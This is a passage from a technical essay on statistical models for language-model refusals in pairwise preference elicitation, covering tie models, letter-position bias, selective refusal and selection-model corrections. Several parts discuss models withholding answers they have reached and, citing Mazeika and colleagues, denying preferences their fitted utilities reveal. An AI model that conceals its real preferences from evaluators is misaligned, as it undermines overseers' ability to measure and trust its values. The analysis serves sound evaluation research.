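Both models can reproduce the counts of 30, 10 and 60 exactly, but they imply different utilities. The utility gap is 0.67 in the Rao-Kupper model, with θ = 4.6, and 1.10 in the Davidson model, with ν = 3.5. Dropping the refusals also gives 1.10, because dividing P(i ≻ j) by P(j ≻ i) in Davidson's model cancels D and ν and leaves exp(u_i − u_j), as in Bradley-Terry. A researcher who accepts that every refusal is a statement of indifference can therefore still estimate a gap of 0.67 or 1.10 instead of the 0.41 that half votes produce.

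Refusals start to affect the Davidson gaps when many pairs share a single value of ν. A pair with few refusals must then have a large gap, because ties in the model are most likely between outcomes with similar utilities. The best-fitting utilities also make each outcome's expected wins plus half its expected ties equal to the observed total. Each refusal therefore does count as half a vote for each outcome, but the conversion from votes to utilities depends on ν. A combined share of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of 1.10 when ν is 3.5, and to a gap of 0.41 only when ties are impossible.

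We can't determine which tie model is right from a single pair, because each has two free parameters and fits the three proportions perfectly. With many pairs, a researcher can fit each tie model to some of them and check how well it predicts refusals on the rest. Both tie models predict more refusals when the outcomes are close in utility. If a language model refuses to compare one life with a thousand as often as it refuses closer comparisons, neither tie model describes its refusals well.

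### Indifference in the order of the letters

A model may be able to express indifference without refusing. As the example of the car and the $3,000 showed, GPT-4o sometimes answers "A" whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues argue in an appendix that language models have learned to give the same letter in both orders when they have no preference but must choose. They found that on pairs where the more popular option got less than 70% of the replies, GPT-4o leaned toward "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, leaned strongly toward "B".

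They then fitted utilities with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging markedly improved predictions on held-out pairs for a wide range of models. They call this strong evidence that models use the letters to signal neutrality.

Critics of forced choice object that a person might reject a question's premise, or prefer to do nothing, and then pick an option only because the format requires one. Defenders reply that indifferent people also have to pick something, and that a random utility model correctly records their answers as an even split. This reply addresses indifference, but not respondents who reject the comparison, whose answers may split just as evenly.

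The improvement from averaging has another possible explanation. A model might simply favor one letter, and the bias might decide the answer whenever the preference is weaker than the bias. To see the difference, write the log-odds of naming the first option as

u_first − u_second + β,

where β is the bias toward the first position. Suppose the true gap between x and y is 1 and β is 5. When x comes first, the model names it 99.8% of the time. When y comes first, the model names x only 1.8% of the time. The average is 50.8%, which a Bradley-Terry fit converts into a gap of 0.03. With ten runs in each order, all 20 replies would be "A" about 81% of the time, and the researcher would conclude that the model was indifferent when the gap was 1.

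The car example is consistent with either explanation. At $10,000 and at $1,000, GPT-4o's preference was strong enough to overcome any bias toward "A". At $3,000 its preference was weaker than the bias, but not necessarily zero.

If Mazeika and colleagues are right, their finding also weakens the case for half votes. When a model can express indifference by always answering "A", its refusals are less likely to reflect indifference. Researchers could look into this by checking, for pairs that drew both refusals and answers, whether the answers keep the same letter or the same outcome when the options are swapped.

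### Declining as a third option

A model might also refuse because it would rather decline than name either outcome. A researcher can represent this by giving declining its own utility, c, and treating each question as a choice among three options:

P(i) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_j) + exp(c)),

P(refuse) = exp(c) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_j) + exp(c)).

Economists call this a multinomial logit model. With 30 choices for x, 10 for y and 60 refusals, setting the utility of y at 0 puts x at ln 3 = 1.10 and declining at ln 6 = 1.79. The gap between x and y is again the same as when the refusals are dropped. Including the refusals adds a reference point, because they show which outcomes the model would rather name than decline to answer.

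This model and the tie models differ in where they predict refusals. With the values of ν and c that fit the example, both models give a 60% refusal rate for x and y. The table shows the rates they predict with the same values for three other pairs.

| Utilities of the two outcomes | Davidson tie model | Declining as a third option |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 63% | 13% |
| 3 and −1 | 32% | 23% |
| −1 and −1 | 63% | 89% |

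In the tie model, the refusal rate depends only on how far apart the two outcomes are in utility, so the model refuses two equally good outcomes as often as two equally bad ones. If declining is a third option, the model refuses mostly when both outcomes are bad. A researcher with enough pairs can see which pattern the data follow. If the refusal rate instead depends on the subject, such as whether the question mentions nationality, c varies between pairs. Giving each pair its own c would fit any refusal rate, but the researcher could then learn nothing about the utilities from the refusals.

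The three-option model also makes the strong assumption that adding the chance to decline draws from x and y in proportion to their popularity, so the odds between them stay the same. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The assumption fails when declining resembles one option more than the other. Suppose a model must choose between intervening in an accident and leaving events alone, and it picks each in 50 of 100 runs. Given the chance to decline, it might decline in 40 of the 50 runs where it would have left events alone, and in none of the others. The remaining answers favor intervening by 50 to 10, which implies a utility gap of 1.61, while the forced choices imply a gap of zero.

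Researchers can test whether permission to decline changes the odds between the two options by giving a model the same pairs with and without that permission. If the odds change, a nested model, which treats declining and the option similar to it as close substitutes, would be a better choice.

Declining has a clearer meaning for tasks than for outcomes. A model that declines two tasks does neither, so a researcher can add "do neither" to the comparisons as another item. The model would rather skip any task that ranks below it. But a model that declines to choose between a kayak and a fall in global poverty brings about no particular state of the world. It may prefer the world as it is, but the prompt doesn't describe the current state of the world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their outcomes are relative to an unstated baseline, which each language model can fill in for itself.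 For example, a model that believed cancer had already been cured might assign little utility to the news of a cure.

The writing experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* contains refusals that look more like genuine opting out. In one version, the models were told that a winning entry would fund something harmful, and they sometimes refused to write. The team removed these refusals and compared the remaining entries with ones written for a competition that funded nothing. Entries for the harmful cause won only 40.5% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. That figure reflects quality only when the model agreed to write. It probably understates how strongly the models responded to the harmful outcome, because refusing to write is a stronger response than writing badly.

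Harmful outcomes led to refusals and worse writing, while swapping a high-utility outcome for a low-utility one had no reliable effect on quality. The models may therefore follow a rule against assisting with harm that is separate from the preferences the utilities measure. But the team did not place the harmful outcomes on the utility scale, so those outcomes might instead have had lower utility than anything in the four domains.

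### When the options have no ranking

A utility function assigns each outcome a real number, so for any two outcomes it either ranks one higher or ranks them equally. It therefore cannot represent a model that has no ranking of two outcomes. Giving them equal utilities would mean that the model considers them equally good, which is different from having no ranking.

Philosophers distinguish the two cases by slightly improving one option. Suppose a model refuses to choose between saving 10 people in country X and saving 10 in country Y. If it considers these equally good and prefers saving 11 people in X to saving 10 there, it should also prefer saving 11 in X to saving 10 in Y. If it still refuses to choose, equal utilities cannot explain both refusals. Saving 10 people in X and saving 11 there would both have the same utility as saving 10 in Y, which contradicts the model's preference for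 saving 11.

Language models seem to prefer saving more people over fewer when both options involve the same group. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility, computed within each religion, species or country, averaged 0.9998. It is harder to tell whether models also stop refusing to choose between different groups when one option saves more lives.

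A tie model can account for some of these refusals, because one extra life may be too small a difference to cross its threshold. Refusals over large differences are harder to fit. Suppose the language model always refuses to choose between 1,000 people in country X and 10 in country Y, and between 1,000 in Y and 10 in X. If both utility differences fall inside the threshold, the difference between 1,000 and 10 people within at least one of the countries must too, so the tie model predicts refusals for that choice as well. If the language model readily makes that choice in both countries, no single threshold fits.

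The car example resembles an improvement test, but the sum more than tripled before GPT-4o settled on the money, so the example doesn't show whether there is a range of sums that GPT-4o cannot rank against the car. Smaller increases would be more informative. If GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000, its answers should begin to favor the money at slightly higher sums, unless a bias toward "A" hides the change.

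A model may also refuse because it follows a deontological constraint, a rule that holds whatever the consequences, such as never ranking people by nationality. The conference version of *Utility Engineering* lists these constraints among the limitations of its approach. It says that utilities can encode them "only by contorting the utility representation with infinite values", and concludes that utilities are necessary but not sufficient for a complete account of value.

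Infinite utilities can partly represent a rule against an outcome. If every outcome that involves torture has a utility of minus infinity, the model will always choose an outcome without torture over one with it. But when both options involve torture, the difference between their utilities is minus infinity minus minus infinity, which is undefined. A rule against comparing outcomes is harder still to represent, because it forbids ranking them even when neither is bad. Assigning minus infinity to lives saved in X would make the model always choose lives saved in Y, which is a ranking the rule forbids. Assigning infinite utility to declining would make the model refuse that comparison, but also every other one, unless the researcher assigned it only to the comparisons the rule covers, in which case the rule would determine when the model refuses.

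The natural way to treat an incomparable pair is to record it as unranked and leave it out of the fit. In practice this looks the same as dropping the refusals, except that the researcher also reports that the pair has no ranking. The fitted utilities will still rank the pair if other comparisons connect the two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's utilities imply it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly, and they regard the exchange rate as a value that the denial conceals. If GPT-4o has no ranking of lives by country, the rate describes a trade that it would decline to make.

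The fit gives their view some support. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of its held-out preferences, compared with 50.3% for a model that answered at random, so its forced choices do follow a fairly consistent order. But that figure covers 500 varied outcomes, most of them unrelated to nationality. The utilities could be this accurate overall even if the model would leave a small group of comparisons unranked when the prompt allowed it.

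### Refusals that become votes by accident

Researchers can also count refusals as answers by accident, if they divide the number of choices for x by a fixed number of runs and give the remainder to y. Suppose a model chooses x 30 times, chooses y 10 times and refuses 60 times. Then x gets a share of 0.30 and y gets 0.70, so the gap is −0.85 and the model appears to prefer y. If the researcher divides the choices for y instead, y gets 0.10 and x gets 0.90, for a gap of 2.20. These two gaps are the worst-case bounds, the results of giving every refusal to one option and then to the other. The researcher reports one bound or the other depending on the order in which the program lists the outcomes.

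*How AI Systems Think About Education* asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to choose between descriptions of how an AI system might teach. Its formula divides the number of choices for x by 10. The paper reports no refusals and describes the responses as binary, so there is no sign that the error occurred. Frequent refusals are also unlikely, because most of the questions compare ways of teaching and none is about whose life to save.

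If the team applied the formula as written, the published distribution rules out refusals in 4,112 pairs (39.9% of the total), because their share of 1 requires ten choices for x. The 3,494 pairs with a share of 0 could contain refusals, since ten refusals, ten choices for y, or any mixture of the two would produce that figure. A fixed denominator of 10 makes every share a multiple of 0.1 whether or not the model refused, so finding only such multiples in the published data does not show whether it did. All 102,960 responses are public, so anyone can settle the question by counting those that name neither letter.

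## The case that refusals hide an answer and dropping them biases utilities

A language model may reach an answer and then decline to give it. For example, training a model not to disparage any nationality might stop it from stating how it ranks two countries without changing the ranking. Its refusals would then hide answers, mostly of one kind. A researcher who drops the refusals keeps only the answers the model was willing to state, which can be a skewed sample of the answers it reached.

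A few lines of algebra give the size of the distortion. The examples use invented numbers, and the algebra does not show that any real model behaves this way.

### The shift in a single pair

Take two outcomes, i and j. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is i, counting the answers it withholds. Let r1 be the probability that it refuses when its answer is i, and r0 the probability that it refuses when its answer is j. It then names i with probability p(1 − r1) and j with probability (1 − p)(1 − r0), so the odds of i among the kept answers are

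[ p / (1 − p) ] × [ (1 − r1) / (1 − r0) ].

The first bracket is what the researcher wants to know. Taking logarithms, dropping the refusals shifts the log-odds by

ln[ (1 − r1) / (1 − r0) ].

If r1 equals r0, the shift is zero and the deletion is harmless for that pair. In the earlier example, the model withheld 40 of its 70 answers for x and 10 of its 30 for y, so it stated 43% of its answers for x and 67% for y. The shift is therefore ln(0.43/0.67) = −0.44, which lowers the log-odds from 0.85 to 0.41.

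The bias depends only on the ratio of the two answer rates, so the overall refusal rate is a poor guide to it. If a model refuses 90% of the time whichever answer it has reached, there is no shift. If it refuses 5% of the time when its answer is i and never when it is j, the shift is −0.05. Refusal rates of 95% for i and 90% for j also differ by five points, but the shift is −0.69 because the answer rate for i (5%) is half that for j (10%).

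Dropping even rare refusals can bias the fitted utilities when a model nearly always chooses one option. Suppose a model choosing between x and y names x in 970 of 1,000 runs, names y in 10 and refuses in 20, each time because it was about to name y. Dropping the refusals raises x's share only from 97% to 99%, but it raises the log-odds from 3.48 to 4.57, a difference of ln 3. If the two outcomes were lives in two countries and utility rose with the logarithm of the number of lives, the estimated exchange rate between them would be wrong by a factor of three.

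### From one pair to the whole scale

Now suppose each outcome k has its own probability ρ_k of refusal when the model is about to name it, whatever the alternative. In a comparison of i and j, r1 is then ρ_i and r0 is ρ_j, so the log-odds among the kept answers are

u_i + ln(1 − ρ_i) − [ u_j + ln(1 − ρ_j) ].

This is a Bradley-Terry model again, with different utilities. Instead of u_k, the researcher recovers

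v_k = u_k + ln(1 − ρ_k),

up to the usual constant. Each outcome loses utility according to how often the model withholds it.

Suppose x, y and z have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model refuses 60% of the time when it is about to name x and never otherwise. Dropping the refusals changes x's fitted utility by ln 0.4 = −0.92, from 1 to 0.08, while y and z stay at 0.5 and 0, so x falls from first place to second. The table shows what the researcher would see, on average, in 1,000 runs per pair.

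| Pair | Would name the first | Names the first | Names the second | Refuses | First's share after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 622 | 249 | 378 | 373 | 40% |
| x and z | 731 | 292 | 269 | 439 | 52% |
| y and z | 622 | 622 | 378 | 0 | 62% |

Transport economists know this result from surveys that recruit travelers according to the choice they made, for instance by sampling extra train passengers because few people take the train. *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) shows that fitting a logit model without correcting for the unequal sampling shifts the constant for each mode of transport by the log of its sampling rate, but leaves the estimated effects of travel time and cost correct. Here 1 − ρ_k corresponds to the sampling rate. But a researcher who fits a separate utility to every outcome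 estimates only such constants, so the bias affects every utility.

Epidemiologists rely on the same property when they recruit patients and healthy people at different rates. As the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains, a logistic regression on such a sample estimates the slopes correctly but not the intercept. This suggests that selective refusal would do less damage if the model refused more often when it was about to name whichever option came first. The shift would then favor the second option by the same amount in every pair. A Bradley-Terry model with a term for the advantage of the first position would absorb this shift and leave the utilities intact. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes such a term for taste tests and home teams.

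The direction of the bias depends on whether the model is reluctant to choose an outcome or to reject it. For example, a model might readily favor rescuing a particular group but refuse when it is about to reject that rescue. Let λ_k be the probability that the model refuses when k is about to lose. Dropping refusals then removes a fraction λ_k of k's defeats, which raises its fitted utility from the true value u_k to u_k − ln(1 − λ_k). If the model in the example refused only when z was about to lose, and did so 60% of the time, z's fitted utility would rise from 0 to 0.92 and overtake y's. A researcher who knows only that refusals cluster around an outcome therefore can't tell whether its fitted utility is too high or too low.

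Dropping refusals can change exchange rates a great deal. Mazeika and colleagues fit the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to each good. If a model withholds its choices of a good with probability ρ, whatever the quantity, dropping those refusals changes b by ln(1 − ρ) and leaves a alone, so the curve fits as well as before. If a = 1 and the model values lives in two countries equally, withholding 60% of its choices for the first country makes 2.5 lives there look equal to one life in the second. A rate of ten to one would require withholding 90% of those choices, and the model would then refuse about 45% of direct comparisons between equal numbers of lives. A researcher could detect a refusal rate that high by counting refusals in the raw replies, so selective refusal alone is an unlikely explanation for a large exchange rate when refusals are few.

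### Why the usual checks pass

Researchers usually test fitted utilities on held-out pairs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* requires an accuracy of at least 0.85 on these pairs, and all its fits pass. But if outcomes differ only in how often the model withholds answers that choose them, the kept answers on the held-out pairs follow the biased utilities too. With enough replies, the fit correctly predicts the share of kept answers that choose each outcome in every pair.

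In the example, the biased utilities match the majority of kept answers in all three pairs. The true utilities match it in only two, because they rank x above y. A researcher who compared the two by held-out accuracy would therefore prefer the biased utilities.

A check for cycles cannot detect the bias either. Mazeika and colleagues sample sets of three outcomes and estimate the probability that the model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. For the largest models, this probability is below 1%. The biased choice probabilities come from a Bradley-Terry model, so only sampling noise can create cycles. Comparing predicted and observed wins also cannot detect the bias, because the fitting equations force each item's expected number of wins to equal its observed number, as Butler and Whelan note.

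Robustness tests can reveal the bias only if the refusals change between conditions. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with labels other than "A" and "B", and after long passages of software code, and found that the utilities correlated strongly across the versions. This is good evidence that the utilities don't depend on wording, but a model would pass whether it withheld the same answers in every version or withheld none. Asking each question more often only brings the fit closer to the biased values. They also trained linear probes, simple functions of a model's internal activations, to predict the fitted utilities. Because those utilities come from the same preference data, the probes' accuracy is not an independent check.

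The refusal counts do contain extra information, but they can't establish whether the model is withholding choices of x. A researcher might suspect that it is, because in the table it refuses 37% of the questions about x and y, 44% of those about x and z, and none about y and z. But the wins and refusals would be just as likely if the true utilities of x, y and z were 0.08, 0.5 and 0 and the model refused at those rates whichever answer it had reached. The two explanations differ only in the hidden answers. All 373 refusals between x and y conceal a choice of x under the first explanation, compared with about 40% under the second.

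Such a rival always exists. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that any model in which missingness depends on the missing values has a counterpart in which it does not, with exactly the same fit to the observed data. The counterpart keeps the fitted distribution of the observed data and changes only the assumption about the missing values. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) reaches a similar limit through a test that fills each gap with a random draw from the fitted model and compares the completed data with that model. In the example, filling in the refusals from the biased utilities would give data that match those utilities perfectly.

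Despite the theorem, researchers can still argue that one explanation is more plausible than the other. With three outcomes, the first explanation needs one refusal probability and its rival needs a separate rate for each pair. With 500 outcomes and 8,965 pairs, the first would need at most 500 probabilities, while the rival might need thousands of rates that happen to fit a precise pattern. A researcher could reasonably favor the simpler account, but Molenberghs and colleagues stress that such evidence holds only within a chosen family of models, and that the data cannot show whether that family is right. Samples may also be too small. In the 2012 review *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Manuela Cattelan warns that researchers may need a very large number of observations to tell answers missing completely at random from answers missing not at random.

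Selective refusal can make the kept answers fit a single scale badly. This can happen when the probability of withholding x depends on the alternative, because the shifts may then be inconsistent across pairs. For example, a shift of −1 between x and y, with none between y and z or between x and z, cannot come from one change to each utility. But poor fit has many other causes, and a good fit does not rule out hidden answers.

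### Thurstonian utilities

The exact formula holds only for logistic models. *Linear Model and Extensions* cites Kagan's 2001 proof that the logistic link between scores and probabilities is the only one for which selection on the outcome changes only the intercept. In a Thurstonian model, the same selective refusals also bias the utilities, but the size of the shift depends on how strong the preference was.

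Suppose again that the language model states only 40% of its choices of x and all its choices of the alternative. In a Thurstonian model where every outcome's utility has a standard deviation of 1, dropping the refusals lowers x's mean utility relative to the alternative's by 0.80 if the language model would have chosen x half the time, by 0.71 if it would have chosen x 90% of the time, and by 0.51 if it would have chosen x 99% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the drop is 0.92 in each case. No single change to x's mean reproduces all three Thurstonian shifts, so the Thurstonian model cannot fit the kept answers perfectly.

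This misfit could in principle expose the bias, but it is tiny. With means of 1, 0.5 and 0, the kept answers about x and y and about y and z together predict a share of 55.4% for x over z, while the actual share among the kept answers would be 55.9%. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of answers per pair, and Mazeika and colleagues collect 20. They also fit a separate variance to each outcome, which could absorb some or all of the difference. The order of the fitted means changes as it did before, with y above x.

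A simulation by Bierlaire and colleagues shows that uneven sampling can bias more than the constants when the model isn't a simple logit. They generated 507,600 travelers who chose between a train, a car and a planned high-speed line according to a nested logit model, in which some options are closer substitutes than others. They then drew 100 samples of 5,000 travelers in which 60% were train passengers, compared with 13% of the population. When they ignored the uneven sampling, most of the estimates were significantly wrong. A preference study could have the same problem if it uses this kind of model to estimate effects such as that of the number of lives saved.

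### Distortion when one scale is not enough

If no single scale reproduces the model's choices, dropping refusals can change the utilities even when refusing has nothing to do with the answer, as an earlier example showed. A more extreme version of that example shows how much the utilities can depend on the missing comparison.

Suppose the true log-odds are 1 for x over y, 1 for y over z, and 0 for x over z. The first two comparisons imply that x is two units above z, while the direct comparison implies that they are equal. With the same number of answers for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit puts x above z by about 0.63. If the model refuses half the questions about x and z, the fitted gap grows to 0.97, and if it refuses 90% of them, to 1.67. If it refuses them all, only the comparisons with y remain, and the gap is 2. The true log-odds are the same in every case, so the model would still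 have split evenly between x and z had it answered.

Suppose x and z each represent rescuing the same number of people, but in different countries, and y is a sum of money. A model trained not to rank nationalities may refuse to choose between x and z but still compare each with y. With a = 1, the fitted exchange rate between the two countries rises from 1.9 to 7.4 as the direct answers disappear. The fitted utilities then imply that the model has a strong national preference, even though it would have shown none if it had answered the direct question.

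*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, published in September 2026, gives evidence that such conflicts between direct and indirect comparisons are common. Its tests use a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y and y over z, each at least half the time, the rate at which it picks x over z should be at least the larger of those two rates. Every Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition, as does a Thurstonian model with equal variances. The example above violates it because the first two rates are 73% and the third is only 50%.

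The team asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair within four sets of 50 items. Two sets had factual answers, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The others were jokes and the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. For nearly every combination of model and task, the choices departed from a single ordering by more than sampling noise could explain, and they still did when the prompt wording and presentation order were held fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, yet strongly favored sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

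A model that mixes up to five orderings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for the half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for the city populations and jokes. The paper includes the caveat that correlated noise might account for some of what look like separate orderings. This matters little for refusals, because the violations show that one scale is an approximation, whatever causes them. According to the paper, language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical situations. If so, refusals may be most common in the kind of task where a single scale fits worst.

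Mixed orderings can also produce hidden answers like those described earlier. In the paper's analysis of human responses to the Moral Machine, the dominant ordering has 59% of the weight and protects children and pregnant women, while another has 26% and protects people of high status. Suppose a language model follows two such orderings equally often. Its log-odds for saving a child over an executive are 2 under the first and −2 under the second, so overall it saves each half the time. If it refuses in 80% of the runs where it follows the second ordering and in none of the others, the child is saved in 75% of the kept answers, and the fitted gap is 1.12 instead of 0.

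### Broken links and the choice of questions

Frequent refusals can also break the links between outcomes that a fit needs. Butler and Whelan show how to find the breaks. Draw an arrow from i to j whenever i has beaten j at least once, and then look for paths:

- If paths run both ways between two items, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a path runs only one way, the fitted probability is 1 and the utility gap is infinite.
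- If there is no path in either direction, any probability from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

Selective refusals remove arrows in one direction. If a model always refuses when it would choose money over a life, but answers when it would choose the life, the kept answers include no case in which money won. The fitted utility gap between them is then infinite, unless other answers supply a path back. The formula for the biased utilities gives the same result, since ln(1 − ρ) falls without limit as ρ approaches 1.

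In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, people who compared jokes could answer that neither was funnier. The team dropped those ratings, and the remaining ones still linked every joke to every other in both directions. In the Moral Machine data, however, the human votes split 60 kinds of character into groups of 54 and 6 that were not linked in both directions, so the team drew its 50 items from the larger group. Leaving items out is more transparent than letting a prior place them on the scale, but a preference study that did this would lose the outcomes the model was least willing to compare.

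A link that survives can also rest on too few answers to be reliable. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that estimates may become unstable when the network of comparisons is sparse or poorly connected. Suppose only one pair connects the outcomes about money to those about lives. If the model answers that pair in all 20 runs and the answers split 15 to 5, the log-odds are 1.10 with a standard error of 0.52. If it refuses in 16 of the runs and the other four split 3 to 1, the estimate is still 1.10 but the standard error is 1.15. That uncertainty carries over to every exchange rate between money and lives.

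Adaptive selection can make these problems worse. In the first example, the fit puts x 0.08 above z instead of 1, so the algorithm treats the two as nearly tied and compares x with other outcomes close to z. The new answers agree with the biased utilities and so reinforce the error.

When one utility scale can't fit all the choices, the algorithm's selection of pairs can also change the result. Let x and z now stand for two groups of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives in two countries. If the model refuses most comparisons between the groups, the indirect answers push their utilities apart. The algorithm favors pairs with close utilities, so it will then ask about fewer pairs with one outcome from each group, although those comparisons could have brought the groups' utilities back together.

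Mazeika and colleagues also describe an optional last step that adds "pseudolabels". If the fit predicts the choice for an unsampled pair with enough confidence, the software records that prediction as if it were the model's answer, then fits the utilities again. A pair that drew only refusals might qualify if the software counts it as unsampled. With a threshold of 0.85, for example, the gap of 2 between x and z would be large enough, because it predicts that x wins 88% of the time. The researcher would then replace a refusal to compare two outcomes with a confident choice inferred from answers to other questions.

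### Renormalized token probabilities

As noted earlier, rescaling the next-token probabilities of "A" and "B" so that they sum to one has the same effect as dropping refusals. If the original probabilities are q_A and q_B, the share for "A" becomes

q_A / (q_A + q_B).

Sampling many replies at temperature 1 and dropping those that begin with neither letter would give the same share. The selective bias is also the same. If "A" stands for outcome i, then q_A is p(1 − r1) and q_B is (1 − p)(1 − r0), so the log-odds shift by ln[(1 − r1)/(1 − r0)].

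Researchers are more likely to notice refusals when they sample replies than when they rescale probabilities. Suppose q_A and q_B are 0.03 and 0.01 for one model, and 0.75 and 0.25 for another. The rescaled share of A is 0.75 for both, so both models get the same utility gap. In 20 sampled replies, however, the first model would name an option less than once on average, and anyone looking at the data would see that it almost never answers.

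Researchers can keep this information by reporting q_A + q_B for each pair. The remaining probability is only a rough measure of refusal, because a reply that begins "Option A" or "The first" is still a choice, and a refusal may begin with the word "A". For a model that reasons before it answers, the probabilities are informative only at the point where it states its choice, and by then the reasoning may already have determined whether it refuses.

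## Selection models that estimate choices and refusals together

Dropping refusals biases the utilities when a language model refuses more often if it is about to name one option than if it is about to name the other. A selection model tries to estimate that difference from the data instead of assuming it is zero. It combines a choice model, which gives the probability f(y) of each answer y, with a refusal model, q(r | y), where r records whether the model refused. Their product,

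P(y, r) = f(y) · q(r | y),

is the probability that the language model reaches answer y and then states or withholds it.

### How a refusal enters the likelihood

When the language model names an option, the researcher sees both y and r, and the run contributes a single product to the likelihood. When it refuses, the researcher doesn't know y, so the run contributes a sum over both answers:

P(refuse) = f(i) · q(refuse | i) + f(j) · q(refuse | j).

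In the earlier example, a model would have named x in 70 of 100 runs but withheld 40 of those answers, and would have named y in the other 30 but withheld 10 of those. The probability of a refusal on that pair is 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.5. As shown earlier, f cancels when the two refusal probabilities are equal. Here they are 4/7 and 1/3, so f stays in the sum and the refusals affect the fit.

Statisticians call this a composite link. Dittrich and Hatzinger, in *Paired Comparison Preference Models*, introduce it with blood groups. A child with blood group A may have inherited an A allele from both parents, or an A allele from one and an O allele from the other. The blood group doesn't show which, so its probability is a sum over the possible combinations. From the blood groups of 422 people, they estimate that 25% of alleles are A, 70% are O and 5% are B.

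The method works here because genetics provides the structure that the data lack. If the two alleles are independent draws from the same pool, two free allele frequencies determine the frequencies of all four blood groups. A selection model for refusals needs a comparable rule, which the researcher has to assume.

### A refusal term for each item

Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012), in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, combine the Bradley-Terry model with a model of missing answers. Let y_jk be 1 if a respondent would choose item j over item k, and −1 if the respondent would choose k. The log-odds of refusing are then

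ln[ P(refuse) / P(answer) ] = α_jk + β_jk · y_jk.

α_jk sets the general tendency to refuse the pair, and β_jk measures how strongly refusing depends on the withheld answer. The odds of refusing are exp(2β_jk) times as high when the answer is j as when it is k. If β_jk is zero, dropping the refusals does not bias that pair's share.

The data cannot determine a separate α and β for every pair. The model therefore gives each item its own α and β, and adds the two items' terms together:

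α_jk = α_j + α_k and β_jk = β_j + β_k.

Dittrich and colleagues illustrate the model with a survey that compared five qualities of teachers. They found little evidence that missing answers depended on what the respondents would have chosen.

Their version treats all of a respondent's answers as one observation, so the number of possible patterns doubles with each comparison. Six items give 15 comparisons and 32,768 patterns, before counting the ways answers can be missing. Hatzinger and Maier (2025), in *prefmod*, the manual for the software that fits their model, recommend no more than six items, or five if respondents can also say they are undecided. A study of a language model can avoid this limit by asking each question in a fresh conversation. The researcher can then treat the runs as independent and multiply the likelihoods of the pairs, even with 500 outcomes.

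Refusals could also depend on more than the two options in the question. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, assume that each observation starts as a full ranking, of which the researcher sees only the items in certain places, such as first and second. Suppose a language model ranks three outcomes afresh in each run. It picks the top one with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, picks the second from the remaining two in proportion to the same probabilities, and refuses any question involving the outcome it ranked last. When it answers a question comparing the strongest outcome with the weakest, it picks the strongest 69% of the time, compared with 86% if it never refused. Dropping the refusals would reduce the Bradley-Terry gap between them from 1.79 to 0.81.

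### The Vienna survey

Dittrich and Hatzinger apply the item model to a 2010 survey at the Vienna University of Economics. The 98 students compared four statements about migration, numbered as follows:

1. Foreigners increase crime rates.
2. Foreigners take away training positions.
3. Foreigners are a burden for the social welfare system.
4. Foreigners threaten our culture.

For each of the six pairs, students chose the more likely consequence of migration, answered "can not say", or answered "refuse to say". The analysis treats "can not say" as a third answer with its own parameter, and only "refuse to say" as missing. Each refusal therefore contributes a sum over three possible answers instead of two.

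The survey produced 588 comparisons. Students chose the lower-numbered statement in 236, chose the higher-numbered one in 143, could not say in 124 and refused in 85 (14%). Pairs that included a statement about culture had the most refusals, with 16 to 18 each, compared with 10 to 14 for each of the other pairs.

The table compares four versions of the refusal model by their deviance, a measure of misfit.

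| Refusal model | Deviance |
|---|---|
| Every comparison has a 50% chance of refusal | 1353 |
| One refusal rate for all comparisons | 1023.4 |
| A separate α for each statement | 1018.5 |
| A separate α and β for each statement | 978.7 |

Giving each statement its own α did not significantly improve the fit (p ≈ 0.18). Adding the four β terms reduced the deviance by 39.8. If every β were zero, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about five times in 100 million. Dittrich and Hatzinger conclude that the answers were missing not at random.

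They illustrate the result with welfare and culture. The fitted odds of refusing are exp(2 × (1.6111 − 0.7903)) = 5.16 times as high for a student who would have chosen welfare as for one who would have chosen culture. In the fitted model, the welfare group refuses 26% of the time, the culture group 6%, and students who could not say 13%.

The β terms also changed the estimated worths, which are the items' Bradley-Terry strengths scaled to sum to 1. Hatzinger and Dittrich (2011) plot the worths with and without the correction in *prefmod*, a talk about the same software. Crime and welfare are nearly level at the top if refusals are assumed to be missing completely at random, but crime moves ahead in the selection model. The published selection-model estimates imply worths of 0.47 for crime, 0.36 for welfare, 0.09 for training positions and 0.08 for culture. The correction therefore mainly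 separated the top two statements, while training positions and culture stayed far behind.

The significance test may overstate the evidence. It assumes that a student's refusals are independent given the answers, but some students may refuse more often than others. Among the first six students in the data file, three made all seven refusals, and one of those three made four. If the rest of the file is similar, the 85 refusals contain less information than the test assumes. Hatzinger and Maier label the missing answers "forced NAs" without explaining the term, so it is not entirely clear how the answers came to be missing.

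### The numbering problem

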